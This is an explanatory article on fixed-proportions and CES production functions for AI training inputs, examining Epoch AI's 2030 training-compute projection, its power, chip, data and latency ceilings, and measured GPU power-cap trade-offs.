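# Fixed-proportions and constant-elasticity-of-substitution production functions for AI training inputs

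## Production functions and the elasticity of substitution

Training a leading AI model takes specialised chips, electricity, data, calendar time and researchers. Economists use a production function to describe how such inputs combine. It is a formula that gives the most output obtainable from given amounts of inputs. Any forecast of how large a training run can be by 2030 assumes a production function, at least implicitly, because the forecaster has to decide whether a shortage of one input stops the run from growing or whether the developer can make up for it by buying more of the others.

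The fixed-proportions function, also called the Leontief function after Wassily Leontief, requires inputs to be combined in fixed ratios. In the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, a single number, the elasticity of substitution, sets how easily one input can replace another. Cantore and Levine (2011) recount in *Getting Normalization Right* that the CES function appears in Robert Solow's 1956 essay on economic growth and that Kenneth Arrow and colleagues generalised it in 1961. Those economists were modelling capital and labour, not AI training inputs such as chips and power.

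### Ten chips and one megawatt

Suppose a data centre has ten chips and one megawatt of power (a real megawatt runs hundreds of chips). Its output is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it performs in a month, scaled so that the initial output is 1. The owner then buys ten more chips but cannot get more power. If each chip must either draw its full tenth of a megawatt or stay off, the new chips sit idle and output stays at 1. If the owner can run all twenty chips more slowly, so that each draws half the power but does more than half the work, output rises but does not double.

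An isoquant is the curve of all input combinations that yield the same output. If the chips cannot slow down, the isoquant for an output of 1 is an L with its corner at ten chips and one megawatt, since adding only chips or only power does not raise output. If they can slow down, the isoquant bends gradually instead of at a corner, and the owner might get the same output from twenty chips and two-thirds of a megawatt.

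The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent and output stays constant. Suppose the owner uses ten chips per megawatt, and power then doubles in price relative to chips. To produce the same output at the lowest cost, the owner would keep ten chips per megawatt at σ = 0, because neither input can replace the other. The ratio would rise to about 14 at σ = 0.5, 20 at σ = 1, and 40 at σ = 2.

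Economists call two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The threshold is 1 because σ determines how an input's cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it, changes when its price rises. If the price of power rises and σ = 1, the owner cuts back on power just enough to keep its cost share constant. Power's share rises if σ is below 1 and falls if σ is above 1.

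Prices are convenient for defining σ but not necessary. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) treats training a language model as a firm's decision and defines σ through the slope of the isoquant, the rate at which one input can replace the other with output unchanged. A firm that minimises its costs picks the point where that rate equals the price ratio, so this definition gives the same σ as the one based on prices. The slope definition also works for inputs that have no price, such as calendar time.

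### The three formulas

The fixed-proportions function for two inputs is

y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂)

where y is output, x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the inputs, and each a is the amount of that input needed per unit of output: ten chips and one megawatt in the example. Here σ = 0. The formula needs very little data, which is often why people use it. Chalkley, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *The properties of a Leontief production technology for Health System Modeling*, chose it for a simulation of Malawi's health system because no existing or foreseeable data would let them estimate a CES function, whereas they could find out how much staff time and how many supplies one treatment requires. They also found that the rigidity softens with aggregation. When a second treatment draws on the same staff and supplies in random amounts, the average output of the first has curved isoquants, as if its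 inputs could partly replace each other. A rigid ratio for one machine therefore does not settle the matter for a whole company or country.

For the other two formulas it helps to measure everything against a baseline point, the observed mix of inputs and output. From here on, let x be the amount of an input divided by its baseline amount, so that twenty chips is x = 2, and let y be output divided by baseline output. The fixed-proportions function shrinks to y = min(x₁, x₂). The Cobb-Douglas function is a product of powers,

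y = x₁^s₁ · x₂^s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the cost shares at the baseline and add up to 1. Its elasticity is always 1. The CES function, for any number of inputs, is

y = (Σ s·x^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Σ means a sum over all the inputs. The exponent ρ (rho) carries the elasticity, through σ = 1/(1 − ρ), or equivalently ρ = 1 − 1/σ. Complements have a negative ρ (σ = 0.5 means ρ = −1), and substitutes have a ρ between 0 and 1. Rutherford (1995), in *Constant Elasticity of Substitution Functions*, recommends this "calibrated share form" to builders of large economic models, partly because the older formulas are messy and invite mistakes. The modeller reads the shares off the accounts and has only σ left to choose.

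Cobb-Douglas and fixed proportions are both special cases of CES. As σ goes to 0, CES approaches the minimum of the inputs because the large negative exponent shrinks the plentiful input's term. For example, with twenty chips (2 units of ten), one megawatt, half of spending on each input, and σ = 0.1, ρ is −9. The chip term is 0.5 × 2^(−9), about 0.001, and the power term is 0.5, so the sum depends almost entirely on power, the scarce input. Raising the sum to 1/ρ gives an output of 1.08, compared with 1 under fixed proportions.

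Embrey (2019), in *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions*, proves the general case by bounding output above and below. Let m be the smallest ratio of any input to its baseline, and let s be that input's share. When ρ is negative, output lies between m and s^(1/ρ)·m. As ρ goes to minus infinity, 1/ρ goes to zero and s^(1/ρ) goes to 1, so output converges to m.

When ρ is near 0, x^ρ is approximately 1 + ρ·ln x. Substituting this into the formula and letting ρ go to 0 gives the exponential of Σ s·ln x, which is the Cobb-Douglas product. As σ grows without limit, ρ approaches 1 and the formula becomes a weighted sum, y = Σ s·x. This is a poor model of a data centre, because it implies that twenty chips with no electricity could do as much work as ten chips with a megawatt.

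### One baseline for every σ

Textbooks often write the CES function with raw amounts of inputs and no baseline, which makes the so-called share parameters depend on the units of measurement. Embrey gives the example of a goldsmith who uses 100 grams of gold at $40 a gram and one month of skilled labour at $4,000, so each input takes half of spending. At ρ = −1, the share parameter on gold that fits these facts is 0.99 if he weighs gold in grams and 0.0001 if he weighs it in tonnes. Of the function's parameters, only σ has no units. Cantore and Levine compare the share parameters to the constant in Newton's law of gravitation, whose value also depends on the units of mass and distance.

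Raw units cause a worse problem when comparing elasticities. Entering the data centre's ten chips and one megawatt as 10 and 1 in a CES function with equal weights gives an output of 1.8 at σ = 0.5 and 3.2 at σ = 1. But the owner has already measured what ten chips and one megawatt produce, and a new assumption about substitution cannot change that measurement. The baseline form removes the conflict because every x is 1 at the baseline, so y is 1 for every σ. The slope of the isoquant there is also the same for every σ. The functions agree on what the owner has observed and differ only as the mix moves away from it.

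Olivier de La Grandville introduced this normalization in 1989, and Cantore and Levine credit him with reviving the CES function, which macroeconomists had largely dropped in favour of Cobb-Douglas. Klump, McAdam and Willman survey later uses of the normalization in *The normalized CES production function* (2012) and, according to Embrey, recommend using it routinely.

Temple (2012), in *The calibration of CES production functions*, accepts the baseline form as a way to set parameters from data but finds it problematic when economists use it to isolate the effect of varying σ. One reason for caution is that functions with different σ agree at the baseline input ratio and differ elsewhere, so the apparent effect of σ depends on which baseline the modeller chooses. With a baseline of ten chips per megawatt, for example, the functions give the same output at ten and different outputs at twenty,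 while a baseline of twenty reverses this.

The weights may also be wrong, because cost shares are the right weights only if the firm chose the cheapest mix of inputs at going prices. If a supplier rations chips, the firm has fewer than it wants, and its spending on them understates how much one more chip would add to output.

### What happens when one input stops growing

If power is fixed at one megawatt and σ is below 1, output rises towards but never exceeds s^(1/ρ) times the baseline as the owner adds chips, where s is the cost share of power at the baseline. This is because ρ is negative, so the chip term in the sum shrinks towards zero while the power term stays at s. The limit is Embrey's upper bound with the scarce input fixed at 1. With a share of 0.5, the limit is 0.5^(−1), or 2, at σ = 0.5, and about 5.7 at σ = 0.71, where ρ is −0.4. At σ = 1 there is no limit.

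The table gives output relative to the baseline when power is frozen and each input starts with half of spending.

| σ | ρ | 2× chips | 10× chips | 100× chips | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.45 | 3.92 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.3 | none |

In the column for twice the chips, output differs by about a tenth between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, a gap that noisy data could easily hide. At a hundred times the chips, output under the same two assumptions differs by a factor of fifteen. Evidence from small changes in the mix therefore does little to show which value of σ is right, but forecasts of very large training runs depend on that value.

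The limit is also sensitive to small changes in σ just below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI, calculates the limit for fixed computing power with a share of 0.5. It is about 32 at ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83) and 1,024 at ρ = −0.1 (σ ≈ 0.91). Forethought also warns against relying on such figures. Studies that estimate ρ often observe input ratios that vary by only about a factor of two, and nobody has tested the CES form across the many orders of magnitude over which forecasters extrapolate it. Whether real production obeys the formula's limit at such extreme ratios is an open question.

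Cost shares matter as much as σ. If the frozen input accounts for 10 percent of spending at the baseline, the limit on output is 10 times its baseline level at σ = 0.5 and over 300 times at σ = 0.71. If it accounts for 90 percent, the limits are 1.1 and 1.3 times. Under fixed proportions the share makes no difference, so a missing component worth a thousandth of the budget would stop the whole run, just as missing chips would.

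The value of the fixed input rises sharply well before output reaches its limit. With ten times the chips, one megawatt of power and σ = 0.5, one percent more chips adds 0.09 percent to output, while one percent more power adds 0.91 percent, so the owner would pay a great deal for more power.

With more than two inputs, a single σ makes every pair equally easy to substitute. Chips would replace power as readily as data replaces researchers, which there is no reason to expect. Modellers therefore group inputs in nests, each a small CES function whose output feeds a larger one. Chips and power might combine into computing with one elasticity, and computing might combine with data under another. Embrey proves that in the baseline form the shares multiply, so if chips take 80 percent of spending on computing and computing takes 75 percent of all spending, chips take 60 percent of the total. Rutherford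 lets one input enter several nests to match elasticities that differ from pair to pair. His four-input example has an elasticity of 1 between capital and labour, 0.3 between labour and energy, and 0.1 between energy and materials. The choice of groups is an assumption, and it changes the effect of a shortage. If power is fixed and σ is below 1 in the computing nest, computing has an upper limit, but total output has one only if the elasticity between computing and data is also below 1.

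### Output of what?

So far, y has stood for FLOP. Writers on AI also use production functions for model quality and algorithmic progress, often with the same symbols and sometimes in the same argument. The elasticity of substitution is different for each output, because the inputs and isoquants are different.

FLOP come from chips, power and time. A run's total FLOP is its training compute, which the 2030 projections forecast. Data does not limit training compute directly. Hao and Merrill count six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a fragment of text) in training, so a developer who is short of text can still use any amount of compute by training a bigger model. How much the extra FLOP improve the model is a separate question.

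Training inputs improve a model's quality, which researchers usually measure by the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token. Hao and Merrill derive an elasticity of substitution of about 0.76 between model size and training text from the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022. That makes the two complements, but the estimate does not cover chips and power.

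The CES formula above has constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output. Hao and Merrill measure quality as the inverse of the reducible loss, the part of the error that more scale can remove, and find that doubling both model size and text raises it by only about a quarter. Using this measure as output does not change σ, because it relabels the isoquants without changing their shape, but it lowers the output limit. If half of the reducible loss is due to a shortage of text, enlarging the model indefinitely can at most halve that loss, and so double quality, whereas s^(1/ρ), which assumes constant returns, would give a factor of nine.

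In the model of Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, researchers and the computing power they use for experiments combine to produce research effort, which determines how fast algorithms improve. If σ is below 1, holding one input fixed therefore limits the speed of progress but not the level that algorithms eventually reach. Whether σ is above or below 1 can depend on how the inputs are defined. Using the same records from four AI companies, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity well above 1 when they measured research computing in FLOP, and close to zero when they measured it by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models.

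## The 2030 projection built on four separate ceilings

In August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* They concluded that a developer could probably carry out a training run of 2e29 FLOP (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) by 2030. That is 10,000 times the roughly 2e25 FLOP used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and the same increase as from the rudimentary GPT-2 of 2019 to GPT-4.

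Sevilla and colleagues treated four constraints separately: electric power, chips, data, and the unavoidable delays in the computation, which they call the latency wall. For each, they worked out a ceiling, the largest training run it would allow if nothing else were scarce. The power ceiling, for example, is the power a developer can get divided by the power needed per FLOP. Their projection is the lowest of the four ceilings. This is the fixed-proportions formula, although they describe it in terms of bottlenecks rather than production functions.

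### How Epoch AI built each ceiling

The power ceiling starts from the capacity of all US data centres, about 40 gigawatts (GW) in 2024. At 15 percent growth a year, that becomes about 90 GW by 2030. Data centres that do not serve AI, growing at 8 percent, take up 60 GW and leave 30 GW for AI. Sevilla and colleagues assume that the best-supplied company holds 33 percent of this and devotes 80 percent of its holding to one training run. That makes 26 percent of the total, or about 8 GW. Uncertainty about each step widens the estimate to between 2 and 45 GW, which they convert to 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. (This range and those below are 80 percent intervals.)

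To find out how much power a run of 2e29 FLOP needs, they scaled up a known one. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model with 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts with its share of servers, networking and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run is 5,000 times larger, but three changes reduce the power it needs:

- Chips perform about 28 percent more FLOP per joule each year, which makes a factor of 4 by 2030.
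- Calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers adds a factor of 2.
- Training for longer, with duration growing 20 percent a year, adds a factor of 3.

Together these make 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, and 200 times 27 MW is a little under 6 GW, which is within the 8 GW that Sevilla and colleagues expect one company to have.

The chip ceiling depends on how many H100-equivalents (chips counted by their computing power relative to an H100) manufacturers can supply. Two steps limit output: making high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit and which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates. Based on plans for both, production was expected to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, while each chip's performance improves by 44 percent a year. Excluding chips that other companies own and chips that serve users, the median projection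 is 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The range is 20 to 400 million, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP.

The data ceiling assumes that developers follow the Chinchilla scaling law and train on 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with D tokens uses 6 × D × D/20 FLOP. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, enough for a model of 25 trillion parameters trained with 7.5e28 FLOP. Images and video could add roughly 400 trillion more, if each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens of text. With further allowances for quality and reuse, the supply is between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens, which puts the ceiling between 6e28 and 2e32 FLOP. Because the ceiling grows with the square of the data, a fiftyfold uncertainty about tokens becomes a more than two-thousandfold uncertainty about FLOP.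 Without the assumed ratio there would be no data ceiling, since a shortage of text alone does not limit training compute.

The latency wall arises because parts of training must happen in sequence. The model's parameters are updated after each batch of data, so batches must run one after another. Within a batch, the data passes through the model's layers in order, and the chips have to exchange results at every layer. A run therefore lasts at least as long as the delay per layer times the number of layers times the number of batches, however many chips are used. With a delay of 120 microseconds per layer, batches of 60 million tokens and nine months of training, the largest possible model has 700 trillion parameters, for a run of 6e31 FLOP. Slower links between separate servers lower this figure, and larger batches would raise it. The final range is 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP.

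| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Ceiling (FLOP) | Middle (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW | 2e28 – 2e30 | 2e29 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 – 5e30 | 9e29 |
| Data | 400 trillion – 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 – 2e32 | 3e30 |
| Latency | up to nine months of sequential batches | 3e30 – 1e32 | 2e31 |

The middle value for chips is Epoch AI's median. The others are geometric means of the two ends.

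Power has the lowest middle value, 2e29, which is also the headline figure. The largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and six more years of that growth from 2024 would give the same number. The projection therefore implies that the trend can continue to 2030 before power limits it.

Taking the lowest middle value as the overall limit slightly overestimates it, because another ceiling may turn out to be lower. If the four ceilings were independent and lognormal, with the ranges in the table, the median of the lowest would be about 1e29. The true correction is smaller because the ceilings are correlated, since a boom in AI investment would raise the supply of both chips and power. Sevilla and colleagues describe their supply estimates as conservative, so the actual ceilings may be higher.

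### Why the minimum is a reasonable rule for 2030

The ceilings bind only if the supplies are hard to increase by 2030 and the developer cannot make up for a scarce input by using more of the others.

Lead times are good evidence for the first. In its *Gradient Updates* newsletter, Epoch AI later estimated that a large data centre takes one to two years to build, a very large power plant two to three, a major upgrade of a chip factory about two, and a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds roughly a year. Sevilla and colleagues add that US transmission lines take about ten years, that new generators recently waited five years on average for a grid connection, and that transformers take up to two years to arrive. A chip factory commissioned at the end of 2026 would barely contribute to a training run in 2030. Lead times can shorten under pressure.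 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

The second condition depends on hardware. A developer buys chips with a set power rating and installs them in a building whose grid connection and cooling match that rating. Once the building is finished, the ratio of chips to power can change only a little. Nvidia releases a new chip generation about every two years, so developers have perhaps two more chances before 2030 to change the ratio by buying different chips. Over twenty years, manufacturers could redesign chips to cope with scarce power, and the assumption of a fixed ratio would be much harder to defend.

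A fixed-proportions model is also practical, because it needs little data and the supplies are very uncertain. Even at σ = 1, the surplus of chips over power in the table would raise the projection by a factor of two or three, while estimates of the power ceiling alone span a factor of a hundred.

### Substitution inside the ceilings

The ceilings allow more substitution than the rule that combines them. Of the factor of 24 in the power arithmetic, 8 comes from better chips and 8-bit numbers, which reduce the energy each FLOP takes. The remaining 3 comes from longer training, which uses the same energy but draws it more slowly, so the developer substitutes calendar time for power. A 2e29 FLOP run as long as Llama 3.1's would need 625 times as much power, or 17 GW, about twice what Sevilla and colleagues expect one company to have. With 8 GW, a run of that length could reach only about 9e28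 FLOP. The headline figure therefore already assumes substantial substitution, but the amount is fixed and does not depend on how scarce power is.

Developers can also substitute time for chips. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the hardware for a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion, and roughly half that if the run lasted twice as long. How much longer developers would let a run last depends on competition, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date when it is released.

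Another substitution lets a developer escape the limits of a single site. One campus might get 1 to 5 GW by 2030, enough for 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. Spreading the run over many campuses gives access to 2 to 45 GW, but the sites must exchange updates after every batch, so the developer needs fibre and network switches in place of local power. One of the best switches of 2024 would have held a run between sites to 3e28 FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues expect faster switches by 2030, with 8 to 32 of them on each link, and this network would support 3e29 to 2e31. In their simulation the power ceiling is

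max(campus power, min(distributed power, bandwidth))

with each term converted to FLOP. The inner minimum treats power and network capacity as fixed proportions. The outer maximum lets the developer choose whichever arrangement allows the larger run.

In the data ceiling, computing power can substitute for text. Training on the same text ten times counts as ten times the data, which raises the ceiling a hundredfold because the ceiling depends on the square of the data. The median estimate assumes about five passes, which cancel out a fivefold discount for low-quality text, and the high end assumes ten. Developers could also use synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that generating it would take about as much computing as the training itself, so a developer could get past the data ceiling by doubling its FLOP. They left synthetic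 data out of the range because the evidence was mixed.

### The signs in Appendix A

The simulation behind the ranges also links training time and power. Sevilla and colleagues repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain quantity and correlated some of the quantities. Appendix A lists these correlations with a reason for each. One row gives +0.5 between the length of the training run and the growth of US data-centre capacity, on the grounds that people will want to train for longer if power is a large constraint. But that reason implies that longer runs go with slower growth in power, so the correlation should be negative. The row for run length and chip production has the same +0.5 and the same kind of reason. A third row gives −0.7 between run length and improvement in chip performance, which agrees with its explanation that slow improvement goes with longer runs. In the other two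 rows, either the sign or the explanation is wrong.

The sign of the correlation between power and duration affects the width of the range because a run's FLOP are proportional to power times duration. If the correlation is positive, the simulation pairs scarce power with short runs and plentiful power with long ones, which widens the range. If it is negative, long runs partly make up for scarce power, which narrows the range.

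The extremes show how large the effect could be. Sevilla and colleagues calculate that 5 GW for 100 days would yield about 7e28 FLOP. At that rate, 2 GW for two months yields 2e28 and 45 GW for nine months yields 2e30, which are the ends of the published power range. Pairing the lowest power with the longest run and the highest power with the shortest gives 8e28 and 4e29 instead, which narrows the range from a hundredfold to fivefold.

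A correlation of 0.5 in either direction is much weaker than these perfect pairings. If power and duration are lognormal, with 80 percent ranges of 2 to 45 GW and two to nine months, the 80 percent range of their product spans a factor of about 60 at a correlation of +0.5, 30 at zero and 15 at −0.5. These figures overstate the effect of the correlation, because it applies only to the growth of national capacity, one of several things that determine the power for a single run. The middle of the range is the same under either sign. The low end moves most in practical terms, because a developer short of power would have the most reason to train for longer.

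### Buying more power is not substitution

Sevilla and colleagues judge power to be the tightest constraint, but its supply to be easier to expand than chip production. This does not imply that σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs, is above zero.

The data centre from the previous section, with twenty chips and one megawatt, shows the difference between expanding supply and substituting one input for another. Its owner has ten chips too many. Buying a second megawatt expands supply, which restores the old ratio and doubles output, moving the owner to a higher isoquant. This works just as well at σ = 0, and the choice depends on what a megawatt costs and how soon it can arrive. Running all twenty chips slowly on the one megawatt is substitution. The gain from it depends on σ, so the owner needs to know how much work the chips can do with less power each.

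Sevilla and colleagues estimate that cost. An H100 costs about $30,000. A gas plant with carbon capture to supply its 1,700 watts costs up to $4,000, and electricity for a nine-month run costs about $2,000 more. Power therefore adds 20 percent to the price of the chip. By 2030 they expect a dollar to buy eight times as many FLOP per second as in 2024, with each FLOP per second needing a quarter of the power. A dollar's worth of chips would then draw twice as much power, and power would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips.

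Power is affordable at that price and would make up 29 percent (0.4/1.4) of spending on the two. If its price doubled and the developer kept the ratio fixed, the bill for both would rise by 29 percent. A company willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars might well pay that. The obstacles are construction time, permits and climate commitments, so Sevilla and colleagues assume no power beyond what utilities and independent analysts forecast. They expect, however, that a developer planning three to five years ahead could get considerably more by paying for new plants.

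A company can also outbid other users for inputs. If TSMC devoted all its most advanced factories to AI chips, the chip ceiling would rise to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP. Outbidding others for power is harder in the United States, where regulators oversee what utilities charge. Outbidding doesn't increase the world's supply, but it has the same effect on the company's training run as building a new plant.

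A training run of 1e30 FLOP in 2030 would exceed the projection fivefold, but it would be evidence against fixed proportions only if power supplies had stayed near the forecast. If the developer had built five times as many power plants, the run would be no evidence about σ.

### What has changed since 2024

Epoch AI returned to the question of power in August 2025 with *Scaling Intelligence*, a report written with EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. The report forecasts that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. It calculates growth in power demand by dividing growth in training compute by growth in run length and in energy efficiency. If compute grows fourfold a year, run length by 26 percent and efficiency by 40 percent, power demand grows about 2.3 times a year, or 4/(1.26 × 1.4). For the years to 2030, the forecast assumes that run length will grow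 by only 10 to 20 percent a year, so the central estimate rises to 2.6 times a year.

The 6 GW figure from 2024 falls inside this new range, but the forecast estimates how much electricity developers would want if the trend continued, not how much will be available. Epoch AI notes in its summary that growth on this scale may not be feasible, especially at the upper end. The white paper also acknowledges that the factors in its formula are not independent. If runs stop getting longer, the formula assumes that a company would build larger clusters to stay on trend, but the company might instead accept less training compute. How much compute it would give up depends on substitution, which the formula does not model.

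Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, projects that the largest training run of 2030 will use 1e29 FLOP and about 10 GW of power. That is half the compute projected in the 2024 report, with considerably more power. Shorter runs account for most of the difference. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier training runs have settled at about two months, while the 2024 report assumed about seven. At the 2024 report's efficiency, 10 GW for 60 days yields about 8e28 FLOP, close to the new figure. The data constraint has also eased, since *AI in 2030* projects that synthetic data and other media will fill the gap when public text runs out.

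The chip supply has grown about as fast as Sevilla and colleagues expected. Their assumptions imply that the computing power of newly made chips grows by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year, and Epoch AI's statistics page *AI scaling* put the actual figure at about 2.5 in October 2026. Their 2024 assumption that the leading company would have a third of the world's AI chips, based on Google's holdings, looks less secure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google's own AI laboratory probably used less than half of what Google owned. If the leading company had 15 percent and used four-fifths of that for the training run, the chip ceiling would drop from 9e29 to about 4e29 FLOP.

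OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. If they keep their lead in growth, their joint share could double in two and a half years. A smaller gap between the chip and power ceilings also matters for 2030, because a developer can substitute chips for power only if it has chips to spare. If both run short together, the elasticity between them hardly matters, and only a third input, such as time, can help.

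More power may also be available than Sevilla and colleagues assumed. They allowed for 30 GW of AI data centres in the United States by 2030, while EPRI's white paper considers more than 50 GW possible. OpenAI alone had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and forecasts internally that it will pass 10 GW in 2027. However, some planned capacity may not be connected. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects, in its Stated Policies Scenario, that the world's data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. The agency expects delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory to limit growth, and it doubts that all the projects planned in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia will go ahead. Sevilla and colleagues had identified packaging, memory and the grid as weak points two years earlier.

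Developers may also choose to stay well below the ceilings. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models released that year took under 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that this count includes the training after the initial pass over text. A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. For comparison, EPRI's white paper puts xAI's Grok 3 at about 4e26 FLOP in early 2025.

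Kaplan's figure does not change the ceilings, which describe the largest training run that supplies would allow. It does weaken the link between the largest possible run and the best model, since better algorithms let a developer reach the same quality with fewer FLOP. It also means that a company starting from there, with 1e26 FLOP in 2026, would have to multiply its training compute by about 6.7 each year to reach 2e29 in 2030, compared with a historical trend of four to five.

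## Trading chips against power and time

A run's training compute is the product of four terms:

compute = chips × speed × time × utilisation

Speed is the number of FLOP a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips. Each performs at most 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so their combined peak was 1.6e19 FLOP per second. The run lasted about 70 days, a third of the length that Sevilla and colleagues assume for 2030. The chips could have performed 9.6e25 FLOP in that time, but the run took 4e25, so utilisation was about 40 percent. Chips lose the rest while they wait for memory or for each other, or while engineers recover from failures.

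Compute is proportional to the number of chips multiplied by running time, so half the chips running for twice as long perform the same amount of compute. The isoquant between chips and time has the same shape as a Cobb-Douglas isoquant, so the elasticity of substitution σ between them is 1. A developer with few chips can reach any amount of compute by running them long enough.

Power affects the product only through speed, because a chip runs faster when it draws more power. The size of this speedup determines whether a developer who is short of power can make up for it with extra chips.

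### Running more chips more slowly

*Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (Afzal, Li and Panzlaff, 2026) starts from the textbook account of a chip's power, in which the power used for computing is proportional to the clock frequency times the square of the voltage. If voltage has to rise in proportion to frequency, this power grows with the cube of frequency, so speed grows only with the cube root of power. Slowing a chip by a fifth then cuts this power by about half.

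Chips also draw some power however slowly they run, for example through leaking transistors and memory. Let p0 be this fixed power, x the total power per chip, and a the exponent that links speed to the remaining power. Up to a constant,

speed = (x − p0)^a

with a = 1/3 in the textbook case. If N chips share a power supply P, each gets x = P/N, and together they perform N·(P/N − p0)^a FLOP per second. Doubling both chips and power doubles the output. For any production function with this property, economists can calculate σ from output per chip, f(x), and its first and second derivatives:

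σ = −f′·(f − x·f′) / (x·f·f″)

For f = (x − p0)^a, the parts are

- f′ = a·(x − p0)^(a−1)
- f − x·f′ = (x − p0)^(a−1)·((1 − a)x − p0)
- f″ = −a(1 − a)·(x − p0)^(a−2)

The powers of (x − p0) cancel, which leaves

σ = 1 − p0/((1 − a)x)

This formula is an original calculation from the assumed speed curve, not a published estimate, so its accuracy depends on how closely real chips follow that curve.

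Without fixed power, the elasticity of substitution σ is 1. At a = 1/3, output is then N^(2/3)·P^(1/3), so 30 percent more chips on the same power multiply compute by 1.3^(2/3), an increase of about 19 percent. If fixed power is 40 percent of total power, σ is 1 − 0.4/(2/3), or 0.4, and the same increase in chips gives only 11 percent more compute.

In this model σ falls as the owner spreads the power over more chips, and it reaches zero when power per chip is down to p0/(1 − a). In the example with 40 percent fixed power, that happens at 1.67 times the original number of chips, when output is 16 percent above where it started. Beyond that point, the power another chip draws just by being on would reduce output by more than the chip's work would add, so the owner would leave it off. A CES function with σ = 0.4 and the same baseline also gives an 11 percent gain in output for 30 percent more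 chips, but its output keeps rising with more chips, towards a limit of 48 percent above the baseline. The two models give similar results for small changes, but the maximum gain from extra chips is three times as large with the CES function.

Extra chips stop helping at the power per chip where a chip performs the most FLOP per joule. If that power is x*, the formula becomes σ = 1 − x*/x. Engineers routinely measure x*, so the formula is easy to test.

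### Measured power caps

Operators can limit the power a chip draws. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) varied this limit from 200 to 700 watts while training Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on Nvidia's H100 and on the H200, which has nearly the same processor but twice the memory bandwidth. Cutting the limit from 700 to 400 watts reduced the H100's training speed from 30,271 to 24,853 tokens per second, a loss of 18 percent. The H200's speed fell from 34,107 to 22,286 tokens per second, a loss of 35 percent.

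If the chips draw all the power the limit allows, the same power supply can run 1.75 times as many chips at 400 watts as at 700. Total output would then rise by 44 percent with H100s and by 14 percent with H200s. The cube-root curve predicts a rise of 45 percent if there is no fixed power and 15 percent if fixed power is 40 percent of 700 watts.

For the H200, the curve with 40 percent fixed power also fits between these points. At 600 watts it predicts 91 percent of maximum speed, and the measured figure is 93 percent. The curve fails at the bottom of the range, where it implies that the chip cannot work at all at 200 watts. The H200 still ran at a quarter of its full speed at that power.

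The H100 fits less well. Its speeds at 400 and 700 watts imply almost no fixed power, in which case efficiency would have kept rising as the power limit fell, but its work per joule peaked at 400 watts. A likely explanation is that its slower memory limited its speed at the higher power limits and it drew less than 700 watts, so lowering the limit to 400 watts saved less than 43 percent of its power. Estimated from the efficiency peaks alone, σ at 700 watts is 0.43 for the H100, which peaked at 400 watts, and 0.29 for the H200, which peaked at 500. The tests changed the power limit in steps of 100 watts, and an error of 50 watts in the location of a peak would change σ by 0.07.

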